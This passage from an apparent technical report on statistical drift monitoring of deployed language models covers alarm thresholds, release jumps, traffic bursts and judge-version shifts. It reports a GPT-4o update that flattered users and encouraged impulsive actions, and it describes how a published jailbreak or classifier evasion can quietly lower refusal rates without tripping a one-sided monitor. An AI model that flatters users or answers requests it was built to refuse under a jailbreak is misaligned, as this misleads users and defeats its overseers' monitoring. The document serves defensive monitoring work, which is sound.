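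A band shows the level of the metric, its uncertainty and when the curve moved. An e-detector produces a number, such as 12,800, that measures the strength of the evidence but not the size of the change. A team can use an e-detector or a boundary to decide when to raise an alarm, and plot the band for the people who investigate it.

### Adding a judge to a few human labels

Human labels are expensive, so a monitor that relies on them may have very little data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many produced by another model. At each time step, their estimate of the error rate is

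$$\hat R_t = \eta\,\bar J_{\text{unlabelled}} + \big(\bar H - \eta\,\bar J_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average error according to the true labels, and the two $\bar J$ terms are the average errors according to the labelling model, one for the unlabelled items and one for the labelled items. If the labelling model is systematically too strict, this bias enters both $\bar J$ terms and cancels on average. The weight $\eta$ determines how much the estimate relies on the labelling model. The team can adjust it using past data without biasing the estimate.

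The monitor then computes an upper bound for the error rate before deployment and a lower bound for the average error rate since deployment. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any pattern of change, but it requires independent data within each period.

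In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered multiple-choice questions. Each time step had one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones, and they allowed a 25% total probability of a false alarm. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average error exceeded the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest of the five tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In separate runs without harmful drift, the false-alarm rate stayed below the permitted level.

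Even with GPT-4.1, the delay after the limit was crossed was about 170 steps, and a false-alarm probability of 25% is high. To monitor 40 slices with a total false-alarm probability of 5%, a team would have to allow each slice only about 0.1%, which would roughly double the width of the bounds. The monitor is also slow to detect late changes because it averages all results since deployment. If an error rate is 3% for 26 weeks and then 4%, the average takes another 26 weeks to reach 3.5%. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting deterioration rather than brief violations.

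### Which error to limit

The methods so far limit the probability of any false alarm. This familywise error rate suits a team that would roll back a model after an alarm, since even one mistake is then costly. Other teams may prefer a different criterion:

- The expected number of false alarms suits a team with a budget for investigations, such as two unnecessary ones a year.
- The false discovery rate is the expected share of false entries among the slices that the team reports as drifting. If the rate is 10% and the team often reports ten slices at a time, about one of them will be wrong on average.
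- The average run length is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. It suits a permanent monitor whose operators accept an occasional false alarm.

If nothing has drifted, every reported slice is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. Controlling the false discovery rate, the more lenient criterion, therefore helps only when several slices drift together, as they might after a model update.

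Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory behind the average run length. A Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM detector with threshold $h$ has an average run length of at least $h$, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only with the logarithm of $h$. For one slice of the chat service, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 weeks between false alarms, and the detector takes about 2.2 weeks to detect a rise to 4%. Raising the threshold to a million only doubles that delay. False alarms become more frequent across the dashboard as the number of slices grows. If 40 independent slices each have an average run length of 1,000 weeks, the dashboard has a false alarm about every 25 weeks.

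Gösmann and colleagues cite a comparison by Yu and others, which found that controlling the overall probability of a false alarm instead of the average run length delays detection only slightly for a single series of independent observations. They also cite work that questions the average run length as a measure of false alarms when observations are dependent, as they are when the same users return.

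### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a finite average run length is incompatible with the usual guarantees against false discoveries. If the expected time to the first false alarm is finite, the monitor is certain to raise an alarm eventually, even if nothing ever changes. If the team stops and writes its report at that moment, every slice in the report is a false discovery, so the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate both equal one. This holds even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 weeks on average, because a longer run length only delays the false report.

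Their compromise is to measure error relative to the time spent waiting. They define the error over patience as

$$\sup\ \frac{\text{error rate when the team stops at time }\tau}{E[\tau]},$$

where the supremum covers every pattern of drift and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. The error can be the familywise error rate, the false discovery rate or the expected number of false discoveries.

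A team that accepts a 5% error over an expected 52 weeks sets the limit at 0.05/52, or about 0.00096 per week. It may then stop at any time, such as at the first alarm or when its budget runs out, and the error is at most 5% if the stopping rule lasts 52 weeks or less on average. If the expected duration is two years, the bound rises to 10%. The same limit implies an average run length of at least 1,040 weeks, or 20 years.

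For 40 slices this again gives the threshold of 41,600 used above, but the team no longer needs a fixed end date. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that a common threshold for all slices, as in a Bonferroni correction, limits the expected number of false discoveries. A second rule, based on the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the false discovery rate. It finds the largest $r$ for which $r$ slices each have a value of at least $41{,}600/r$, and reports those slices. If ten slices drift together, each needs a value of only 4,160.

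In simulations, they monitored 100 independent series for up to 400 time steps with an error budget of 5%. When half of the series shifted by half a standard deviation, the second rule identified 80% of them after 77 steps on average, compared with 112 for the common threshold. When no series changed, both methods raised a false alarm in 3.1% of runs. Separate detectors that allowed for the length of monitoring but not for the number of series raised one in 97% of runs.

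A team can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, even if monitoring never ends, but the average run length must then be infinite. Dandapanthula and Ramdas obtain this limit with e-processes that give less weight to later starting dates, for example $1/(j(j+1))$ for week $j$. Clear changes then take only slightly longer to detect. In the chat service, a rise to 4% in week 27 would take five weeks to detect instead of four, and the same rise in week 200 would take six.

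### False discovery control along a curve

A bootstrap analysis of a completed period can also control the false discovery rate instead of the familywise error rate. Li, Bai and Wu (2025) do this in *Learning Time-Varying Correlation Networks with FDR Control via Time-Varying P-values* to find which pairs of series are correlated at each moment. They use a multiplier bootstrap to simulate the largest standardised error of each estimated correlation over the whole period. Comparing the estimate at time $t$ with these maxima gives a p-value for each pair at that time. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest of the $N$ p-values is at most $\alpha r/N$, and reports the pairs with the $r$ smallest p-values.

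In one simulation with 15 pairs, nine of them uncorrelated, the target false discovery rate was 6%. At the worst moment, the average share of false discoveries was 5.6% with 450 observations and 5.1% with 600, while the share of real correlations that the method missed fell from 8.8% to 1.5%. In brain recordings, a stricter familywise correction left very few links in two regions where the new method found more, but nobody knows which of the additional links are real.

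The same idea could be applied to drift, with one p-value per slice at each time. If ten of the chat service's 40 slices qualify at once, the p-value threshold for each is 0.0125 instead of 0.00125, and the critical value falls from about 4.02 to 3.41. Li and colleagues prove their result for correlations, so a team would need to use simulation to check the version for refusal rates. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also requires a form of positive dependence between the p-values that is hard to verify from data. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence but divides the thresholds by about 4.3 for 40 slices.

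This method limits the false discovery rate at each fixed time, so its guarantee covers a report whose date the team chose in advance, but not one written because something has just crossed a threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested an earlier monitor with the same kind of fixed-time guarantee, set at 5%, on 100 series that never changed. When they stopped at the first alarm, or after 400 steps if there was none, 91% of runs ended in a false report.

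## Sudden changes, cycles and bursts in production traffic

The smoothed band, the bootstrap and the boundary methods all use data from other days to assess what is happening today. This works if the model's behaviour and the noise around it change slowly. But production systems change suddenly, and their traffic follows the working week and comes in bursts. Some of these changes cause false alarms, while others widen the band so much that real drift goes unnoticed.

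### The formal smoothness condition

The condition concerns the system $D$ from the earlier discussion of dependence, through which Ding and Zhou turn a history of random shocks $\mathcal F_0$ into noise. For some $q > 2$ and some constant $C$, they require

$$\big\| D(s,\mathcal F_0) - D(t,\mathcal F_0) \big\|_q \le C\,|s-t| \qquad \text{for all } s,t \in [0,1].$$

If the same shocks enter the system as it works at time $s$ and as it works at time $t$, the typical difference between the two outputs must be at most a constant times $|s-t|$. The covariates must meet the same condition, and a separate condition requires the metric curves to be smooth.

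If the noise in the chat service's daily refusal rates grows steadily from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points over the half-year, a constant of about 0.5 is enough. If it grows by the same amount overnight, the constant must be at least 91 for daily data and at least 2,184 for hourly data. A jump therefore violates the condition, which requires the constant to stay fixed as the data become denser.

No finite record can disprove the condition, because any 182 numbers satisfy it for a large enough $C$. In practice, the team should check how much the curve and the noise change within one smoothing window, which is 5.2 weeks long at a bandwidth of 0.1.

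Yes-or-no scores violate the condition whenever the refusal rate drifts at all. If the rate differs between times $s$ and $t$, the outcome of a request must differ with probability at least $|p(s)-p(t)|$, and each difference changes the score by 1. The left-hand side is then roughly $|p(s)-p(t)|^{1/q}$, which shrinks more slowly than the gap between the two times. This matters less because the variance $p(1-p)$, which the bootstrap has to reproduce, still changes smoothly. If the rate is constant, the condition holds with $C = 0$, so the false-alarm calculation is safe. However, the theorem doesn't strictly cover the band around a drifting yes-or-no metric.

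Some changes in real traffic are gradual enough for a 5.2-week window to follow with little bias. In the year-long record that Nixon and colleagues analysed, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process) to fewer than 100, while prompts stayed about the same length. Chat requests slowly replaced requests to continue a text.

### Releases and configuration changes

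Model updates cause more abrupt changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

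In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The dates come from Anthropic's public notices, *Model output quality* (2025), and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic also dated the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026. For each duration, the table's last column shows how much of a constant change would remain at the peak of the chat service's smoothed curve.

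| Change | Dates | Days | Left after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 25–28 April 2025 | 4 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 31 | 97% |
| Corrupted output, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25–28 August 2025 | 4 | 16% |
| Corrupted output, Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 9 | 36% |
| Compiler fault, Claude Haiku 3.5 | August–September 2025 | almost 14 | about 50% |
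| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 | 99% |
| Fault that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 | 58% |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | 16% |

All eight were shorter than the 36-day window. A four-day change would have to raise the refusal rate from 3% to about 7.5% before the smoothed estimate reached the edge of the band, even though the average of those four days alone would be nine standard errors above the baseline. A second monitor with a shorter window can catch the short faults that smoothing hides. If the team computes separate four-day averages for all 40 slices, the Bonferroni critical value is about 4.2, and a change that fills one of these periods needs to raise the rate by only about 2.1 percentage points to reach that threshold.

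A lasting step is easier to detect but hard to date. If a release permanently raises the rate from 3% to 5%, the smoothed curve starts to rise 2.6 weeks before the release and levels off 2.6 weeks after it. On average, the band leaves the 3% baseline about three days before the release, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the release did not cause the increase. The smoothed curve also leaves large residuals on both sides of the step, which widen the band there by about 18% if each day has its own multiplier and by roughly half with seven-day blocks. The wider band can hide other drift in the same weeks.

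If the team knows the date of a release, it can split the series there and smooth each part separately, so that no window crosses the step. Testing each part for constancy cannot detect the step between them, so the team must also compare the two sides. With three releases in the half-year and 40 slices, there are 120 comparisons. If the team allots them one percentage point of its 5% error rate, their critical value is about 3.93. When the team compares the four weeks before a release with the four weeks after, a step must then be about 1.1 points to raise an alarm. The band is left with four percentage points of the error rate, which raises its critical value from 4.02 to about 4.08, before any allowance for the new edges created by splitting.

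Frequent updates can leave most of a series near one of those edges. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, or two to three per half-year. With three splits in 26 weeks, about 21 weeks lie within 2.6 weeks of an edge, where the smoothing window is incomplete. The Claude Code changes were even closer together, with three changes and their three reversals in 47 days and gaps of 22, 12, 3, 6 and 4 days between successive dates. Splitting at each date leaves too little data in most of the parts for a useful curve. It is better to define slices by what each change affected. For example, the deleted reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a slice of those sessions would have needed only two splits for that fault.

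A team needs a dated log of changes to routing, compilers, hardware and prompts as well as models, because a list of releases will not contain every relevant date. The server-routing fault began on 5 August, but Anthropic reports that its impact grew from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ. If a fault like this raised the refusal rate of affected requests from 3% to 10%, the rate for all Sonnet 4 requests would rise by only 1.1 percentage points in that hour.

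After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised to use gradual rollouts more. These allow a comparison that doesn't assume rates change smoothly over time. The old and new versions run side by side, so both receive traffic from the same weekdays, with the same reactions to the news. If half of a slice's 2,000 weekly requests go to each version at random, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of 0.76 points after a week. If only a tenth go to the new version, the standard error is 1.3 points.

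None of this helps detect changes in a behaviour that nobody measures. OpenAI compared versions of GPT-4o on a small group of users before the launch, and those users seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic similarly admitted the 2025 faults went unnoticed internally for too long.

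### Jumps at unknown dates

Ng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series*, allow a series to change smoothly for a while, break, and then change smoothly again. They distinguish a jump, where a parameter moves abruptly to a new level, from a kink, where only its slope changes abruptly. A kink satisfies the smoothness condition above, but a jump does not. Their method has three steps:

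1. Scan the series by comparing short stretches before and after each time, and list the times where the difference is largest.
2. Keep the subset of these times that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and what it leaves unexplained. This removes candidates that arose by chance.
3. Re-estimate each remaining date from a longer stretch of data, then simulate the fitted model many times to obtain a confidence interval for the date.

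An interval for the date of a break is useful because the team can check whether it contains a release. Allowing smooth change between breaks also matters, because a model that assumes constant behaviour between them would show one slow drift on a dashboard as a series of apparent updates. Ng and colleagues cite earthquake records in which such a model needed far too many breaks.

However, the method of Ng and colleagues is poorly suited to finding jumps in a refusal rate, because it assumes that the series has mean zero and so finds breaks in the variance and in the dependence between successive values, not in the level. A jump from 3% to 5% does change the variance, from $0.03 \times 0.97$ to $0.05 \times 0.95$, but this change is harder to detect. With two weeks of daily rates on each side, the difference in level is about 4.6 standard errors, while the difference in the logarithm of the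 variance is less than one. The CUSUM tests and e-detectors described earlier are better at finding a jump in the level. The team can instead use the method to find where the noise changed, and so decide which days to pool when estimating standard errors.

The first step also requires windows that each contain at most one break and enough data to detect it. Daily data cannot provide such windows when changes are three to six days apart, as they were in April 2026.

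### Daily and weekly cycles

Nixon and colleagues found that traffic was heaviest in the afternoon and evening, UTC, especially on weekdays, and that this pattern lasted all year. Xiang and colleagues also found afternoon peaks, with steep drops in the early morning. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests to a worldwide platform over four months and found no strong daily cycle in the number of requests. However, the unevenness of arrivals within each five-minute window did follow a clear daily cycle, so traffic can vary by time of day even when the request count stays flat.

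These studies counted requests, not refusals. A metric could vary with the time of day because people ask different things at night or because the model behaves differently under load. Anthropic denies the second explanation for its own models, stating that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that is right, a regular daily cycle in a Claude metric comes from changes in the requests.

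A cycle that is smooth from hour to hour becomes steep when the formula rescales the whole record to length 1. If a refusal rate swings weekly between 2% and 4%, its steepest slope is 0.9 points a day, or 163 points per record length for a half-year record. Doubling the length of the record doubles the rescaled slope.

However, a weekly cycle rarely causes false alarms in the middle of the record. A 36-day window covers about five cycles, and averaging reduces this swing of one point either side of 3% to about 0.01 points. At the end of the record, the window covers only half as many days and gives the newest ones the most weight, so the local constant estimate still swings by about 0.1 points either side of its average, and the local linear estimate by nearly 0.3. If the latest estimate rises every Wednesday and falls every Sunday, that is a sign of the weekly cycle.

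The greater danger is a band that is too wide, because the cycle stays in the residuals and is treated as noise. In this example, the band is about 22% wider than it should be if each day has its own multiplier, and 35% wider with three-day blocks. With the 7- or 14-day blocks recommended earlier, the cycle cancels out. The team can also use an earlier period to estimate each weekday's usual deviation, then subtract it.

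Daily averages remove the daily cycle only if each day's sample covers all hours in the same proportions. If the scoring job starts to run later and draws mostly evening requests, the metric will jump with no change in the model or its users. Sampling a fixed number of requests from each hour and weighting them by that hour's traffic prevents this.

Half a year of data is too little to correct for a yearly cycle. Nixon and colleagues saw daily requests climb through mid-2025, peak in late summer and autumn, and then fall. One year of data cannot show whether that pattern was seasonal or reflected the rise and decline of a platform. A refusal rate that rises from September to December may reflect the school year, and only data from a second autumn can show whether it does.

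### News, viral prompts and other bursts

Request traffic is highly uneven. In the FineServe data, Zhang and colleagues found that the busiest 5% of seconds contained nearly 9.5% of requests even in the steadiest group of models. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the share reached 15% to 18% in some hours. *Prism* (2025) examined four production traces and found that the request rate at a given time was hard to predict from the previous day. Even in the steadiest trace, the set of busy models changed 54 times an hour on average. Nixon and colleagues found that busy periods tend to follow one another.

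If the team scores a fixed number of randomly chosen requests each day, a burst matters mainly when it consists of one particular kind of request. None of these studies separates bursts that follow the news from bursts caused by scheduled programs, so the size of the typical effect of news on refusals is unknown.

Suppose a provocative prompt goes viral and makes up 20% of one slice's requests for three days, and the model refuses half of these requests. The daily refusal rate rises from 3% to 12.4%, and the smoothed curve peaks about 1.2 points above the baseline. The result then depends on how the team estimates the noise:

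- If it uses the standard error for a 3% rate, the band extends 0.74 points and the team gets an alarm, although the model treats every type of request as before.
- If it averages the noise over all 182 days, the band extends about 1.06 points, and the burst usually still triggers an alarm.
- If it estimates the noise from the days in each window, the three extreme days make the band extend about 2.5 points. The burst triggers no alarm, but for several weeks almost nothing else can trigger one either.

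No noise estimate solves this, because three days of one viral prompt are a single event, and one event isn't enough for the bootstrap to estimate how often such events occur. The team can recognise the problem by a few extreme daily rates and many nearly identical prompts. It can then move each large group of such prompts to its own slice. It has to set the rule for this beforehand, for example that a group moves if it exceeds 2% of a day's sample. Deleting awkward days after an alarm would be another way of choosing the result, and it could hide an attack that arrives as a flood of similar prompts.

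### Slow wandering that blocks miss

The block bootstrap captures dependence only within each block, so it underestimates noise that lasts for weeks. Suppose a slice's refusal rate varies around 3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and its autocorrelation halves with every four weeks of lag. The smoothed estimate typically differs from 3% by 0.33 points, but seven-day blocks give a standard error of about 0.23, even when the residuals are taken from the half-year average. The critical value of 4.02 is therefore effectively 2.85, and a crossing at any one time is about 75 times as likely as planned.

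Longer blocks do not help much, because half a year contains only a few of these slow swings. A longer record would help, if the team has one. In a single short record, slow random wandering looks the same as real drift, so the team has to decide whether wandering of this size matters. If it does not, the simplest remedy is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, an alarm requires a deviation of about 1.4 points, or 4.4 times the true standard error, which makes false alarms rare again.

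### A reference period that is itself declining

Every monitor needs data that represent normal behaviour. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows what happens when those data contain the fault. Şenol gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B dialogues of 100 turns that required them to track something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, with one exact answer per turn. Each model received 30 dialogues. The difficulty of the questions changed on schedule in 18 of them and stayed the same in the other 12, which were meant to give the detectors examples of "no drift".

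When given the whole conversation, the accuracy of all three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In the dialogues with consistently easy questions, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14%. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy in those dialogues was 82% to 86%.

Şenol set each detector's threshold at the most sensitive value that produced false alarms in at most 5% of the 12 stable dialogues, which meant in none of them. Most configurations that monitored accuracy had no threshold that met this target, because the supposedly stable dialogues kept triggering alarms. Detectors based on other measures met it more often but found at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

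Measures computed without the correct answers were misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the logical coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model can reason consistently from a wrong total, so a dashboard that tracks consistency instead of accuracy can look normal while accuracy collapses.

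The summaries removed the general decline and left only the scheduled changes, but detection remained poor. Şenol tuned rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on accuracy found 6 of 18 changes in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A rule based on coherence found 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues.

Part of the difficulty is the small amount of data in one conversation. For a window of $W$ turns pooled over $m$ dialogues, Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy, $\delta$, that a simple threshold test can reliably detect:

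$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

Here $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong score before and after the drop, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $\beta$ is the desired chance of detection, and $z_q$ is the $q$-quantile of the normal distribution. With 80% accuracy before the drop, a window of 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the limit is 24 percentage points for one dialogue and 5 for 18 dialogues. If the monitor makes 67 successive checks, the limits rise to 38 and 9 points. In simulations with the detectors Şenol used, a drop had to be about 50 points to be detected in a single dialogue, but only 10 points in 18 pooled dialogues.

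The models are small or old by late 2026, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. The size of the collapse may therefore differ in current models, but the calibration problem still applies because it concerns the reference data, not the model. Before using a period as its baseline, a team should test whether the metric was constant during that period. It should also avoid overstating how well it has checked its false-alarm rate. If 12 stable records produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 records without an alarm.

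The study also suggests slicing traffic by position in the conversation, for example into turns 1 to 5 and turns after 20. Otherwise, a growing share of late turns would lower overall accuracy even if accuracy at each position stayed the same.

### Users and attackers who adapt

People change how they use a model in response to what it does. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Such a change is slow enough to satisfy the smoothness condition, but it can make the team's list of metrics out of date. In Nixon and colleagues' records, users who joined later typically sent longer prompts than those who joined earlier, so a drift in the average may come from new users rather than from a change in existing users' behavior. Slicing the data by the month users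 joined would separate these two causes.

Attackers can violate a more basic assumption of Ding and Zhou's theory, that the effect of a single shock fades faster than $1/k$ after $k$ days. If someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model answer requests it should refuse, the effect on traffic may not fade until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The smoothness condition also fails if thousands of people start using the jailbreak on the same day.

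A successful attack can also lower the refusal rate, which may look like an improvement. Suppose a team scores 2,000 of a slice's 2 million weekly requests and finds 60 refusals, 20 of them from attackers. If the attackers switch to a prompt that works, the refusal rate falls from 3% to 2%. A team that only watches for increases would miss this, and a rise in refusals elsewhere in the slice could cancel it out. A smaller lasting fall of 0.3 points would be well inside a band that extends 0.74 points, but it could mean that the model answers 6,000 requests a week across the slice that it would previously have refused.

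A bootstrap cannot account for deliberate attacks, because it simulates random errors. The team can send the model a fixed set of known attack prompts every day to check whether its defences have weakened, even if user behaviour changes. It also needs to measure harmful answers directly in a random sample of all traffic, since attackers may learn to evade the classifier that selects requests for scoring.

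### Changes in logging and sampling

A metric can jump because the team changes how it records requests. The records of Nixon and colleagues cover a year, but the field that shows how much of a prompt the system had already processed exists only for the last two months. Treating the missing values as zeros would produce a large jump at the start of the eleventh month.

Changes to the definition of a request are harder to notice. Suppose an app begins to retry every refused request once, the model refuses it again, and the log counts the retry as a new request. Every 100 original requests then produce 6 refusals among 103 entries, so the refusal rate jumps from 3% to 5.8%. If a separate filter instead starts handling a third of the original refusals and records them in another log, the rate falls to 2.0%. A real increase of one point at the same time would bring it back to about 3%.

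Logging changes usually affect many slices on the same day and often change the number of logged requests, so the team should plot request counts and the share of missing values beside its safety metrics. The best fix is to run the old and new logging together for a while. If the team scores the same 2,000 requests under both systems and 1% of the scores differ, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of at most 0.22 points. If the team compares two separate weeks instead, the standard error is 0.54 points and the difference includes any real drift. After measuring the difference, the team can split the series at the changeover and adjust the earlier part by that amount.

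Changing the sample size changes the noise in the measured rate without affecting the true rate. If the team cuts its sample from 2,000 to 500 requests per slice halfway through the 182 days, the standard error doubles. A single noise estimate for the whole period would then make the band about 58% too wide in the first half, which hides drift, and about 21% too narrow in the second. In the second half, the critical value is effectively 3.17 instead of 4.02, so a false crossing at any one time is about 26 times as likely as planned. Estimating the noise separately before and after the cut solves both problems.

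### Weaker conditions for models with many covariates

A team may want to explain a metric by many covariates, such as each request's topic, language, length and source. Bodelet, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) show in *Local Inference for High-dimensional Time Series* that the usual definition of local stationarity can then fail even if every relationship changes smoothly. The definition uses a fixed constant to limit how far the outcome moves from its stationary approximation, and no fixed constant is large enough if the number of covariates keeps growing. If all the coefficients drift at a similar pace, their combined effect on the outcome grows with the square root of their number. With 100 covariates of similar size and little correlation, the outcome moves about ten times as far from its stationary approximation as with one.

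Their weaker condition compares the series $Z_{t,n}$ with a stationary series $\tilde Z_{t,n}(u)$ only at times within a distance $\delta$ of the moment $u$:

$$\Big(E\big\|Z_{t,n}-\tilde Z_{t,n}(u)\big\|^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho} \le C\,\epsilon_n\left(\left|\frac tn-u\right|+\frac{d_n}{n}\right), \qquad \left|\frac tn-u\right|\le\delta.$$

The new factor $\epsilon_n$ may grow with the amount of data, so the approximation can get worse as the team adds covariates. The power $\rho$ is at least 1, and $d_n$ allows for effects of earlier values, such as when yesterday's refusal rate helps to predict today's. Bodelet and colleagues keep the errors manageable by assuming that only a few coefficients are nonzero around any given time, though which ones can change. Their estimator, a local version of the lasso, sets the unimportant coefficients to zero. A further correction then gives approximately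 normal estimates with confidence intervals.

The coefficients themselves must still change smoothly, so the condition does not allow for a sudden change from an overnight release. The intervals are also pointwise, so each holds for one coefficient at one time. A team following 100 coefficients over 26 weeks could apply a Bonferroni correction to the 2,600 intervals, which gives a critical value of about 4.27.

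## Finding out what changed after an alarm

A statistically sound alarm shows that a measured curve has moved, but the cause may lie outside the model. In the chat service, the provider of the judge that labels answers as refusals may have updated it, or users may have started to ask for different things. If the judge became stricter, a team could mistakenly roll back a model that still works well, even if the critical value was accurate.

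### Why the band follows the judge

Suppose the judge recognises a share $a$ of real refusals and wrongly marks a share $b$ of other answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the curve that the team estimates is

$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 3\%$, $a = 95\%$ and $b = 0.2\%$, the measured rate is about 3.0%. If an update to the judge raises $b$ to 1.2%, the measured rate rises to 4.0%, even though the model refuses the same requests as before.

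The bootstrap cannot detect this because the fitted curve moves to the new level with the scores. The residuals then look like ordinary noise around a 4% rate, and the band settles around 4%. The band is valid for the share of answers that the judge marks as refusals, which did change.

Updating a judge often shifts its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had successive versions of several judges score the same student essays. All five version changes shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that only one of the upgrades it tested between consecutive versions made a judge reliably more accurate.

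The direction of the shift is hard to predict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma seemed stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 specially chosen proposals, but by only 0.11 on a broader set, and that smaller difference could have been due to chance. A team should therefore test its judge on answers from its own traffic as well as on constructed examples.

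The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a different justification for each. On a dashboard, such a judge would produce a flat curve with small residuals and a narrow band, and so would look very stable.

### Li's test for a changed judge

Li adds a second monitor that watches only the judge. It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The original judge scores them too, and the team records its average gap from the human scores.
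2. During monitoring, the current judge regularly rescores an anchor drawn at random. In Li's main set-up there are 200 anchors, and the judge rescores one for every five new items.
3. An e-process accumulates evidence that the average gap has moved from its original value, in either direction.
4. When the main monitor raises an alarm, the team waits for a set number of further items, the guard window. If the anchor monitor has raised an alarm by the end of the window, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise it is "system".

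The rule relies on the anchors never changing, so their scores can shift if the judge changes but not if the product gets worse. Li tested the rule on 1,200-item streams of assistant answers and of summaries, with any change starting after item 300 and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10% for each monitor. The version change replaced one Gemini judge with another that scored more leniently. The stricter prompt told the original judge to choose the lower score when in doubt.

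| What changed | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 60 runs blamed on the judge | 2 of 60 |
| Judge version | 60 of 60 detected, none blamed on the system | 50 of 60, none blamed on the system |
| Judge prompt, guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 correctly attributed | 120 of 120 |
| System only | 41 of 60 detected, 2 blamed on the judge | 56 of 60, 2 blamed on the judge |

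The perfect result for the version change is less impressive than it looks because, as Li acknowledges, the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge could hardly have triggered it. In a separate comparison of detectors, Li reports a 97% detection rate for the same change, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the judge changed.

The stricter prompt is the harder test because it lowers scores, as a worse product would. In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, and "judge" still counts as the correct verdict under Li's rule. A "judge" verdict therefore doesn't rule out a worse product, so the team still has to rescore recent answers with a judge it trusts.

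Correct attribution depends on the anchor monitor detecting changes about as quickly as the main monitor. The number of correct attributions for assistant answers fell from 110 to 91 when the guard window was 50 items instead of 300. Another test used a larger, artificial shift in the judge's scores, with 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

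The rolling z-test mentioned at the beginning used these same anchor scores. It repeated a 5% test after every new score without correcting for the repetition, and it raised false alarms on 75% of streams without drift. On the summaries, it raised false alarms on 67% of streams. When the judge did change, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms on assistant answers came before the change. A Page–Hinkley test, a classical method that accumulates deviations, stayed within its false-alarm limit after calibration. However, it detected the lenient version in only 8% of runs on assistant answers, no more often than it raised false alarms.

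Li's main set-up costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item. Running a cheap judge on every item accounts for 12.5 percentage points of this, the expensive judge's sample for about 30, and the anchors for 20. A cheaper version costs 21% but misses most real declines. For the chat service, which scores 80,000 requests a week, rescoring 400 anchors every night would add only 3.5%.

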